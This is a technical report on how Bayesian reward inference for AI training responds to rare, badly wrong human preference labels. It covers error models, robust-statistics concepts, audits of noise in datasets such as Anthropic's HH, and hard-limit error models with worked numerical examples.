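# How Bayesian reward inference responds to rare, badly wrong human ratings

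## How a reward is inferred from human ratings, and what one bad label can do

Reward inference uses human judgements to estimate a function that scores how good an output or behaviour is. Developers use it to train AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, for example, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Given enough of these judgements, a statistical method can estimate a scoring function that would explain them. A training algorithm then adjusts the system until its outputs score highly.

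Raters make mistakes, so every method that infers a reward from their ratings needs an assumption about how they err. When the errors are small, many assumptions lead to much the same reward. When a few labels are badly wrong, the results can differ widely, because the assumption determines whether the inference treats a strange label as strong evidence or as a probable mistake. Some assumptions fail safely, meaning that the damage is small and noticeable and the trained system becomes no bolder. Others lead to high confidence in a wrong reward. Telling them apart takes a little probability theory and some terms from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with data that partly violate a model's assumptions.

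### Ratings, comparisons and Bayes' rule

Raters usually give either a scalar rating (a score for one item) or a pairwise comparison (a choice between two). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred. They trained a neural network to infer a reward from the answers, while another algorithm trained the agent on that reward and produced new clips to compare. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks. Comparisons remain common because, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are simple and fit naturally with probability models of choice.

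The plainest reward is a weighted sum. Describe each item $x$ by a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features (its length, say, and its count of factual errors), and let

$$r(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Inferring the reward then means inferring the weights $w$. For language models, a neural network called the reward model replaces the weighted sum, but a single weight is enough to show how a bad label can distort the inferred reward.

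Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, which states how plausible each set of weights is before any label arrives. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of seeing the labels $D$ if $w$ were the true weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability distribution over weights once the labels are in:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

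The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to several kinds of feedback about one hidden reward, with a separate likelihood for each kind. It treats the labels as independent given the reward, so the likelihood is a product with one factor per label.

In the simplest likelihood for a scalar rating $y$, the rating is the true reward plus an error, so $p(y \mid w) = f(y - r(x))$, where $f$ is the assumed distribution of errors. Baur and colleagues use a variant for scales with fixed steps, such as one to five stars. The rater forms a noisy impression of the item, and cutpoints, not necessarily evenly spaced, determine which number of stars that impression becomes.

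For a comparison between $a$ and $b$, what counts is the margin, the difference in reward between the two items:

$$m = r(a) - r(b) = w \cdot d, \qquad d = \phi(a) - \phi(b).$$

A large margin means that the choice should be easy. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the chance of preferring $a$ the logistic function of the margin:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

When the margin is 0, raters choose at random, and when it is 2.2, they choose correctly 90% of the time. The formula determines the size of a reward difference only relative to the noise in the raters' choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this explicit with a temperature that divides every margin. If simulated raters label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%. A small inferred weight can therefore mean that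 raters care little about a feature or that they judge it carelessly, and the comparisons alone are not enough to tell which.

Developers often skip the full posterior and look for the single reward that makes the labels most probable. The training loss of Christiano and colleagues is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so minimizing it finds the peak of the posterior under a flat prior. Classical results about maximum-likelihood estimates are therefore relevant to the Bayesian case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that when the reward is linear, the problem reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, which statisticians have studied for decades. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches the fully Bayesian version with a Gaussian prior, and Hong, Tang and Wang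 (2026) built a variant for language models in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*.

### The likelihood as a claim about raters

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from an assumption about annotators, not from Bayes' rule. They assume that every item has a true reward, which each annotator perceives with some error. The annotator picks whichever item looks better, so a label is wrong exactly when the difference between the errors on the two items outweighs the gap between their true rewards. If that difference in errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a Gaussian distribution, the result is an older model, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, which uses the Gaussian cumulative curve instead of the logistic one.

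When the margin is small, the Bradley–Terry model and a model with Gaussian errors of the same spread give a wrong label nearly the same probability. At a margin of 10, the probability is about one in 22,000 under Bradley–Terry and about one in 57 million under the Gaussian model. Hardly any dataset of ordinary size could show which figure is more accurate, because so few labels fall that far out. Choosing between the models therefore means making an assumption about events the modeller has almost never observed.

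The posterior multiplies the probabilities that a reward assigns to the labels, so a single very improbable label can shift it a lot. Suppose a label has a probability of one in 22,000 under candidate reward A and one half under candidate B. If that label turns up, the odds shift towards B by a factor of about 11,000. If A predicts each ordinary label with probability 0.88 and B with one half, it takes 17 ordinary labels in a row, all favouring A, to cancel the effect of the improbable one, even if that one was a slip of the mouse.

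The derivation also assumes that one true reward exists, which is open to doubt. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that people's preferences change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions that a single number can't represent separately. Bad labels cause problems even if a single true reward exists, so we assume one for the rest of the argument.

### Slips, gross errors and biases

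Raters make several kinds of error, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. The most frequent is a slip on a close call, where the rater picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Even a large number of slips can do limited harm. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a simulation drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from those a noiseless rater would have given. The relation between performance and scale predicted by the theory still held, though a little less tightly. The inference assumed the same kind of noise that the simulation produced, and such noise averages out with enough labels.

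A gross error is a label that is badly wrong, such as a clear preference recorded backwards, a score entered in the wrong column, or an answer from someone who had stopped reading. Gross errors can happen even when one option is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues built into their model a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because human error "doesn't decay to 0" however extreme the difference in reward. Half of all random answers are right by chance, so this amounts to about 5% wrong labels on even the easiest pairs. Audits of real datasets give widely varying rates of wrong labels, and most of those rates count gross errors and slips together.

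Labels can also be systematically biased. A labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and many labellers may share this bias. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who never had a chance to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot unaware of this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available feedback for the worst and updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. The damage comes more from the robot's wrong model of the human than from the human. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulation that assuming the standard noisy-but-rational human, when the real one was irrational in some other way, reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did when the model accounted for it.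 Neither collecting more labels nor discounting outliers helps against a shared bias, because biased labels agree with one another and look like a trend.

From here on, this report covers gross errors that are rare and unplanned. Deliberate poisoning is a harsher setting. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) separates contamination that enters at random, when the data are drawn, from adaptive contamination, in which an adversary modifies the sample afterward and can target its weak points. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show how much targeting matters in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which studies rewards inferred from demonstrations. They prove that a true human policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof changes the human's behaviour at exactly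 the actions that appear in the dataset, and accidental errors are seldom that precise. They also prove that if the human's choice probabilities vary smoothly enough with the reward (the technical condition is strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. However, this smoothness condition is an assumption about people, and they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

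### Terms from robust statistics

Statisticians have studied stray data since the 1960s and have exact words for what it does. Contamination means that a small share of the data comes from somewhere else. In the best-known version, the Tukey–Huber model, most observations follow the intended distribution $F$ and a minority follow an arbitrary one $G$:

$$F_\varepsilon = (1 - \varepsilon)\,F + \varepsilon\,G.$$

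The number $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, on average one label in a hundred could be anything. According to *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), this contamination model shaped the field's general strategy, which is to identify the contaminated minority of cases and give them less weight.

A contaminated label can look normal by itself. Gagnon and Desgagné (2024), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, define an outlier as a combination of features and response that does not fit the trend in the bulk of the data. An ordinary five-star rating is therefore an outlier if it was given to a blank answer.

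Influence is how far one added label moves the estimate. The formal definition, which Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, restate, mixes a vanishing amount of contamination at a point $y$ into the data and measures the response of the estimate $T$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(y) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_y\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

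where $\delta_y$ puts all its probability on $y$. For an average the answer is simply $y$ minus the average, so a rating twice as far out pulls twice as hard, without limit. An estimate has bounded influence if no single label, however extreme, can move it beyond a fixed amount. The median is the standard case: once a new rating lies above the middle of the pack, it makes no difference whether it reads 10 or 10,000.

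A bad label still affects the estimate somewhat when its influence is bounded. For this reason, Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, want influence in rating-scale analysis to be redescending, meaning that it falls back to zero as the label becomes more extreme. For example, a rule could average the ratings but give less weight to those farther from the median, so that a rating three points off still counts a little but one forty points off doesn't count at all. Gagnon and Desgagné prefer the fall to be gradual, because nobody can be sure whether a point at a moderate distance is an error.

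Influence describes the effect of one bad label, while the breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. A single extreme rating can move an average arbitrarily far, but it takes half the ratings to do that to a median. Marusic and colleagues extend both ideas from single estimates to whole posteriors, asking how many arbitrarily bad observations it takes to move the posterior arbitrarily far. With some losses, the posterior never breaks down, even if every observation is replaced with bad data, and they consider this a defect.

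Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression*, distinguish two ways an estimate can become useless. In explosion, the weights go to infinity and the model gives every comparison a probability of 0 or 1. In implosion, the weights shrink to zero and the model gives every comparison the same probability, whatever its features. Implosion is harder to notice because the standard errors stay finite, whereas in explosion they grow without bound along with the weights.

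The last term is leverage, the extra influence a comparison has when its two items differ unusually much in their features. If the feature is length in words, a pair of 50 and 5,000 has far more leverage on the weight for length than a pair of 50 and 60. Leverage matters for comparisons because the label can take only two values, so it can't be extreme in the way a rating can. Victoria-Feser's *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (2002) traces problems in logistic regression to two sources, misclassified responses and extreme feature values. Croux and colleagues call observations with both problems bad leverage points, and these are the most dangerous observations.

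### What it means to fail safely

None of these terms covers everything that matters when a reward is used to train a system. An assumption about rater error fails safely if it passes three tests when some ratings are badly wrong.

1. The estimate moves little. With the bad labels in the data, the inferred reward should stay close to where the sound labels alone would have put it.
2. The posterior shows that something is wrong. It might widen, split into two peaks, or assign a high probability to the hypothesis that a particular label is a mistake.
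3. The trained policy, meaning the system's learned way of acting, becomes no bolder. Bad labels should not make it pursue the inferred reward harder or with less hesitation than the sound labels would warrant.

Bounded influence limits how far the estimate can move, but it doesn't settle the other two tests. Visibility needs a separate test because routine checks can miss the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on data with a growing share of swapped labels and found that the models' accuracy on pairs did not track the size of their reward margins. A developer who watched only accuracy could therefore miss shrinking margins.

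Training a policy means searching for outputs that the inferred reward scores highly, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that this search amplifies errors in the reward. Methods that use the whole posterior should do better, provided that its width reflects the real uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, which the Stanford course covers, the system draws a reward at random from the posterior and acts as though it were true. The system keeps exploring when the posterior is wide and commits when it is narrow. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) also uses a posterior over rewards, to compute high-confidence bounds on how well a policy performs. If one bad label can shift the posterior and leave it narrow, the system commits to the wrong behavior and the bound wrongly indicates that this behavior performs well.

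The tests can give different results. A reward estimate that collapses towards zero has moved a long way, and there may be no sign that it has. Yet the policy will often stay closer to the original model, at least when training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from that model.

### Two running examples

Two small problems make the comparison between assumptions concrete. Each has one unknown number and one label that looks badly wrong.

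In example A, six raters score the same item on an open-ended scale, giving 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5. The first five scores lie within 2.3 points of one another, and the sixth is almost ten times the next highest. The sixth rater may have misplaced a decimal point, since 2.55 would fit among the other scores, or may have seen something the others missed. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on conflicts of this kind, in which different sources of information about the same unknown, here the item's true reward, point to quite different values.

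Example B uses comparisons and a single weight $w$ with a flat prior, so only the labels and the assumed error model shape the posterior. The feature counts factual errors avoided. Raters first judge 100 pairs in which one answer contains exactly one fewer factual error than the other (a feature difference of 1), and 88 of the labels favour the more accurate answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the posterior for $w$ then peaks at $\ln(88/12)$, or about 1.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The 12 dissenting labels are unsurprising, because the model predicts about 12 mistakes per 100 labels when the rewards differ by 2.

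Then one more label arrives, on a pair with a feature difference of 10, and it marks the answer with ten more errors as better. At the current estimate, the margin on this pair is about 20, and the probability of such a label under the Bradley–Terry model is roughly one in 450 million. In a second version of the example, the feature difference is 100, the margin is about 199, and the probability is less than one in $10^{86}$.

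## What audits of preference data have found

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label like the odd one in example B should occur about once in 450 million labels. If raters get even one easy pair in a hundred wrong, the model underestimates the rate of such labels by a factor of more than four million. Several groups' audits of public preference datasets give some idea of how often raters make such mistakes, although fewer of the published numbers are relevant than one might expect.

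Most of the audits cover Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), released in 2022 with about 169,000 comparisons. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company collected them. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and compared two replies at a time. For the helpful part, they asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of harm.

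An audit measures how often labels disagree with a second opinion from a person or a model. A label is an error only if a careful rater with the same instructions would reject it. The disagreement rate overstates the error rate when the second opinion is wrong, or when the two options are so close that either answer is defensible. It understates the error rate when the label and the second opinion share a mistake.

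### Where the figure of 25% comes from

Papers on preference learning often repeat that over 25% of the HH dataset is inconsistent. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) write in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that the dataset "reportedly" contains that much inconsistent feedback, and their own method for finding mislabelled pairs also gives about 25%. For the reported figure, they cite Chehbouni and colleagues, who mainly count something else, and two papers that propose training methods, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). The closest matching measurement is in a paper they do not cite, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024).

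Yeh and colleagues took eight of the best reward models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. For each pair in HH, they counted how many of the eight scored the reply the crowdworker chose above the one they rejected. The table gives the results as percentages of the labels.

| Reward models matching the human label | Helpful part | Harmless part | All of HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the eight | 6.78 | 8.02 | 7.11 |
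| One to three | 14.23 | 30.94 | 18.66 |
| Four to seven | 36.59 | 38.74 | 37.16 |
| All eight | 42.40 | 22.29 | 37.07 |

The top two rows add up to 25.8%, so "over 25%" is the share of human labels that at most three of eight reward models reproduce. It measures disagreement with the models, and nobody had yet checked whether the human or the models were right.

*RLTHF* (2025) reports the same number from a different method. A reward model trained on HH's own labels scored 25% of the pairs the opposite way from their labels. For TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the share was 20%.

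Disagreement on this scale is not evidence of gross errors. In the simulation from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, all the label noise came from the Bradley–Terry model, and even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with a third of the labels. A dataset with 25% disagreement could therefore contain only mistakes between responses of similar quality.

### Using a model to judge human labels

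An auditor who flips every label that differs from a model's ends up with the model's own labels. *RLTHF* reports doing this to HH and then using the resulting labels as ground truth in all its experiments. A method therefore scores well in those experiments if it reproduces the model's labels, whether or not they are better than the crowdworkers'. A language model trained on the new labels beat its starting point 55.7% of the time, against 51.0% with the original labels. But this gain may not mean that the new labels are more accurate, because labels from a single consistent source are probably easier to learn from even when some of them are wrong.

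Most of the human labels that a model flags as wrong can be correct. In a made-up example, human raters get 50 of 1,000 easy pairs wrong, the model gets 150 wrong, and the two sets of mistakes are independent. The model then contradicts about 185 human labels, of which only about 43 are errors. Flipping all 185 triples the number of wrong labels, from 50 to 150. If the raters and the model share a weakness, such as a bias toward confident answers, their mistakes overlap more and the model flags even fewer of the real errors.

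Using several models, or a stronger one, helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH with language models at every stage. For each pair, they found the 15 most similar prompts and showed a model each of these neighbours with its human label. They measured how much this changed the model's probability for the human's choice on the original pair, and flagged the pairs with the most unusual changes, about 5% of the training data. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each flagged pair beside the neighbour that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was wrong. It judged 32.4% of the flagged labels to be wrong, compared with 14.9% of a random sample.

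The 14.9% figure may overstate the error rate of the whole dataset, because the judge saw even the random pairs beside their most contradictory neighbours, which probably made it more likely to call a label wrong. The verdicts also depended on the judge. In HH's test data, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with models from two other companies, at least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors and all three confirmed 38. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Song and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models may partly reflect similarities between them.

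One of their results is less circular. They trained a language model with DPO (direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model) and tested it on unaltered, held-out labels from crowdworkers. Deleting the flagged pairs from the training data, without consulting any judge, raised accuracy from 68.45% to 68.79%, and repairing them according to Gemini's verdicts raised it to 68.96%. These gains amount to about 29 and 44 more correct predictions out of 8,535, each from a single run. They suggest that many flagged labels conflict with what crowdworkers usually chose, but either a careless answer or a considered minority opinion could cause that conflict.

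In other datasets, reward models seem less reliable at identifying wrong labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, some of which used a committee of six reward models to vote on which labels were wrong. On HH, flipping the labels that a majority of the committee opposed raised the trained model's average score, assigned by another reward model, from 6.0 to 7.0. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, flipping them lowered the score from 6.3 to 3.2, although deleting the same pairs raised it to 8.5. If the committee had been right about most of those labels, flipping them should have helped. Deleting only the pairs that all six models opposed also lowered the score, to 3.3, which is hard to explain simply.

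### Audits with human readers

Yeh and colleagues also drew 40 pairs from each row of the table and had three human annotators label every pair and explain their choices. Unlike the original crowdworkers, the annotators could answer that both replies were good or both were bad. The annotators agreed with the original label more often when more reward models did, so the committee's votes carry some information about quality.

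From the annotators' notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

- plain mislabelling
- questions whose answer is a matter of taste
- raters who apply different criteria
- raters who share a criterion but set the bar at different heights
- pairs in which both replies are harmful
- pairs in which both replies are irrelevant or misinformed

The mix depends heavily on the type of pair. Where all eight models and most of the annotators opposed the original label, 64% of the cases were plain mislabelling. In one such pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. Where the annotators disagreed among themselves, only 2% of the cases were mislabelled, and taste, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94%.

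The 64% excludes pairs on which the annotators sided with the crowdworker or chose neither reply, so it isn't the share of wrong labels among all labels that no model matched. It is also based on at most 40 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 15 percentage points.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, examined labels on single texts, such as "toxic" or "safe", in 11 datasets. Their algorithm flags a text whose label differs from those of similar texts, on the assumption that similar texts share the same true label. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from about 2% in the cleanest dataset to 15.11% in the one they built from HH's harmless part. Some of the researchers work at Docta.ai, which publishes the algorithm, but they tested it against human judgement.

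For that test, in-house annotators reread 2,000 online comments that carried toxicity labels. They rejected 415 of the 1,000 labels the algorithm had flagged and 189 of the 1,000 it had not. The flags were therefore informative, but most were false alarms. The algorithm flagged only 4.8% of the dataset's labels, so these rejection rates imply that the annotators would have disputed about 20% of all the labels. Many of those disputes may be over borderline comments, because the study counted a comment as toxic if 30% of its original annotators had called it toxic.

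Zhu and colleagues split each HH pair into two separate conversations and labelled one harmless and the other harmful. If both were harmful, one received a false label even though the crowdworker had compared them correctly, so the 15.11% figure for HH does not measure reversed comparisons. They estimate that harmless and harmful conversations were equally likely, at about 50%, to be labelled "harmless", and they attribute this mainly to the splitting.

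Raters often had to choose between two bad replies. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 replies that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful. A label can therefore be correct even if both replies are bad. A reward inferred from such labels may favour incompetence, but this would be a shared bias rather than the result of gross errors.

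### Whether errors vanish on easy pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate falls towards zero as the margin grows. If a model includes a lapse rate, a fixed chance that the rater answers without regard to the items, the error rate levels off above zero. Telling the two models apart requires error rates on easy pairs, which audits seldom report.

Rater-agreement figures can't show how common gross errors are, because the same figure fits a dataset with many and a dataset with none. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier work in which people agreed with the collected labels 76% of the time for summaries, and with each other 73% of the time for general instructions. If every rater had the same chance of error on every pair, 73% agreement would mean that about 16% of labels were wrong, on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Agreement would also be 73%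 if 54% of the pairs were so close that raters chose at random, and raters never made a mistake on the rest.

Shen and colleagues also tried to compare the noise in four datasets without relabelling anything. They flipped a growing share of the labels, trained reward models on the results and found that the predicted probabilities moved towards one half. This happened faster for HH and for LMSYS, a set of votes on chatbot answers, than for the other two, and they suggest that HH may have been noisier from the start. However, they also found that the two replies in an HH pair tend to be unusually similar, which would make a reward model less confident even if the raters were careful. The test therefore can't distinguish careless rating from difficult comparisons.

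The table from Yeh and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how disagreement varies with difficulty. If a pair counts as easy when all eight reward models favour the same reply, the human label goes against them on 7.11 of every 44.18 easy pairs, or 16%. When the models are split, three or fewer agree with the human label 33% of the time. Disagreement falls as pairs get easier, but it is still far from zero on the easiest pairs this method can identify.

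Part of the 16% must be due to the models, because eight models with similar training can all agree on a hard question or all be wrong. If, going by the annotators' verdicts, at most 64% of the labels that no model matched are plain mislabelling, the mislabelling rate on unanimous pairs is at most about 10%. The small sample makes this ceiling rough, but the 5% of wrong answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their model for even the easiest pairs is well below it.

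Song and colleagues also found that Gemini flagged 11.2% of the labels as wrong even among the pairs that their method ranked as least suspicious. But a judge with a steady false-alarm rate would flag some labels in every group even if all the labels were correct, so this result adds little to the case for a lapse rate.

### Whether errors cluster by rater or by topic

Most of the error models in this report treat mistakes as independent. If mistakes instead come from a few careless raters, a developer can remove those raters or estimate a separate lapse rate for each. If mistakes are concentrated in one topic, the inferred reward may be sound on most topics and badly wrong on that one.

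*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares scores that the same person gave to identical or very similar content. This avoids much of the circularity, because when a person's scores conflict, at least one must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. The data came from PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use a 100-point scale. Scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of these cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

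These percentages are unremarkable on their own, because fifteen points is about one standard deviation of a rater's own shifts, and about a third of Gaussian shifts would be at least that large. But some people rated an identical exchange as much as 90 points apart. That is six standard deviations, which a Gaussian distribution would produce about twice in a billion. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings.

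Few of these contradictions look like gross errors in the usual sense. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 large shifts in ratings of identical content and attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion, as with the greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to weigh different considerations each time. Only four suggested confusion or careless reading, as when a reply that just repeated the prompt was scored 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the counts don't measure how common each type is overall.

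The typical PluriHarms rater gave conflicting scores on about a third of the similar pairs, which means the contradictions did not come from just a few bad raters. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation between people, so a developer can't use them to screen out unreliable raters in advance.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency biases ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points lower, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If carelessness makes people more permissive, more data won't average out the bias. But the causation could also run the other way, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

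Mistakes could also cluster in time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions gradually change their preferences. They have published a protocol for testing this but no results so far. If they are right, bad labels would come in runs, which might look like a trend.

The evidence that errors cluster by topic is firmer. Yeh and colleagues found that when all eight of their reward models agree on a pair, the human label differs from the models' choice 14% of the time in the helpful part of HH and 26% in the harmless part. Their annotators also answered "both are bad" much more often in the harmless part. A crowdworker forced to choose between two bad replies may decide at random or by some trivial detail. A single lapse rate for the whole dataset would then be too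 high for cooking questions and too low for questions about crime.

### What independent relabelling can settle

To measure gross errors without a model as judge, an auditor needs pairs whose right answer is known in advance, such as two answers that are identical except that one contains ten planted factual mistakes. The new raters should see neither the original label nor any model's judgment, and should be allowed to call a tie. If an audit of 300 such pairs finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, and about 1,800 pairs are enough to measure a rate of 5% to within one percentage point. Repeating a few items for the same rater, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would also show whether the mistakes come from particular raters.

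A test like this could show whether the error rate levels off at several percent, which matters most for choosing between a plain Bradley–Terry model and one with lapses. It could not determine whether to use the Bradley–Terry or the Gaussian model, because they differ mainly in how they treat errors far too rare for an audit to detect.

Relabelling is much less useful when two replies are close in quality. If each rater has a 30% chance of choosing the worse reply, two raters will disagree 42% of the time, and the newer label is no more likely to be right than the older one. A majority vote among several raters is more reliable, provided that one reply really is better. When the choice is a matter of taste, extra labels only show how opinion is divided.

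Biases that the new raters share with the original raters are the hardest to detect. If both groups find confident answers equally persuasive, their labels will agree, and the audit will count the mistakes as correct.

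## Errors assumed to have a hard limit

The simplest way to treat errors too rare to measure is to give them a probability of zero. A hard-limit model assumes that a rater is never wrong by more than a fixed amount $L$. In the extreme case, $L$ is zero and the rater makes no errors.

If all errors up to the limit are equally likely, the error distribution is uniform:

$$f(e) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{2L} & \text{if } |e| \le L,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } |e| > L. \end{cases}$$

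Other bounded distributions have different shapes inside the limit, but they all give errors beyond it a probability of zero.

### Inference by elimination

Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the labels, so a reward function that gives any label a probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero. Each label therefore rules out every reward function that would need an error larger than $L$ to explain it. For scalar ratings with uniform errors, all the survivors explain the labels equally well, and inference becomes a process of elimination:

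1. Start with every reward function that the prior allows.
2. Take a label and work out the error that each remaining function implies.
3. Discard the functions whose implied error is larger than $L$.
4. Repeat for the other labels. The posterior is the prior restricted to the survivors.

For comparisons, suppose the rater perceives the margin $m$ with an error that is uniform between $-L$ and $L$. Then

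$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2L} \quad \text{for } -L \le m \le L,$$

and the probability is 0 below that range and 1 above it. A label in favour of $a$ rules out every reward function that puts $a$ behind by $L$ or more. If the rater is error-free, the label rules out every function that scores $a$ lower than $b$.

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, used elimination to learn rules from examples and applied the method to chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of rules that agree with every example so far. Control engineers call a similar method set-membership estimation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, explain that this method keeps every model whose predictions about a machine miss each measurement by no more than a known limit. They defend the limit on the grounds that physical disturbances,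 such as wind gusts on an aircraft, are bounded in practice.

A useful limit is harder to find for raters' errors. On a five-star scale, no rating can be off by more than four stars, so a four-star limit allows every possible rating, whatever the correct one is.

The error-free rater is most common in simulations. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) define a perfectly rational teacher that always prefers the behaviour with the higher total reward. They note that several earlier studies, including one by Christiano and colleagues, tested their methods on this teacher, but they consider it unrealistic and add other teachers, some of which make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues inferred the reward with a model that allows for rating errors, so the labels in those tests had fewer errors than the model assumed.

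### The two examples under a hard limit

In example A, the item's true reward must lie within $L$ of all six ratings. The highest rating is 25.5 and the lowest is 0.3, so the reward must be at least $25.5 - L$ and at most $0.3 + L$. No number satisfies both if $L$ is below 12.6.

| Limit $L$ | Rewards left by the five similar ratings | Rewards left by all six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.4 to 3.3 | none |
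| 13 | −10.4 to 13.3 | 12.5 to 13.3 |
| 20 | −17.4 to 20.3 | 5.5 to 20.3 |
| 24 | −21.4 to 24.3 | 1.5 to 24.3 |

With a limit of 13, the posterior lies entirely between 12.5 and 13.3, at least 9.9 points from any rating. O'Hagan and Pericchi criticize compromises like this, which they associate mainly with Gaussian errors, because the posterior conflicts with the sources it combines. The average of the five similar ratings, 1.5, remains possible only if the limit is at least 24.

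The sixth rating also makes the posterior look more certain. At a limit of 13, it cuts the width of the interval from 23.7 to 0.8. The width is always $2L$ minus the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, so the posterior narrows as the ratings conflict more, and no value is possible once the gap exceeds $2L$. A system using Thompson sampling would treat the item as worth at least 12.5, although five of the six raters gave it 2.6 or less.

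A thousand more ratings like the first five, between 0.3 and 2.6, would not change the interval, because only the highest and lowest ratings affect it.

In example B with a limit of 3, the first 100 labels put the peak of the posterior at a weight of 2.28, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. At that weight, the model predicts 88 correct answers in 100. The odd label is on the pair with a feature difference of 10, where any weight of 0.3 or more would make the margin at least 3 and the label impossible. Adding this label lowers the peak to 0.26, a shift of about ten of the original standard deviations. It also reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06, about a third of its earlier value.

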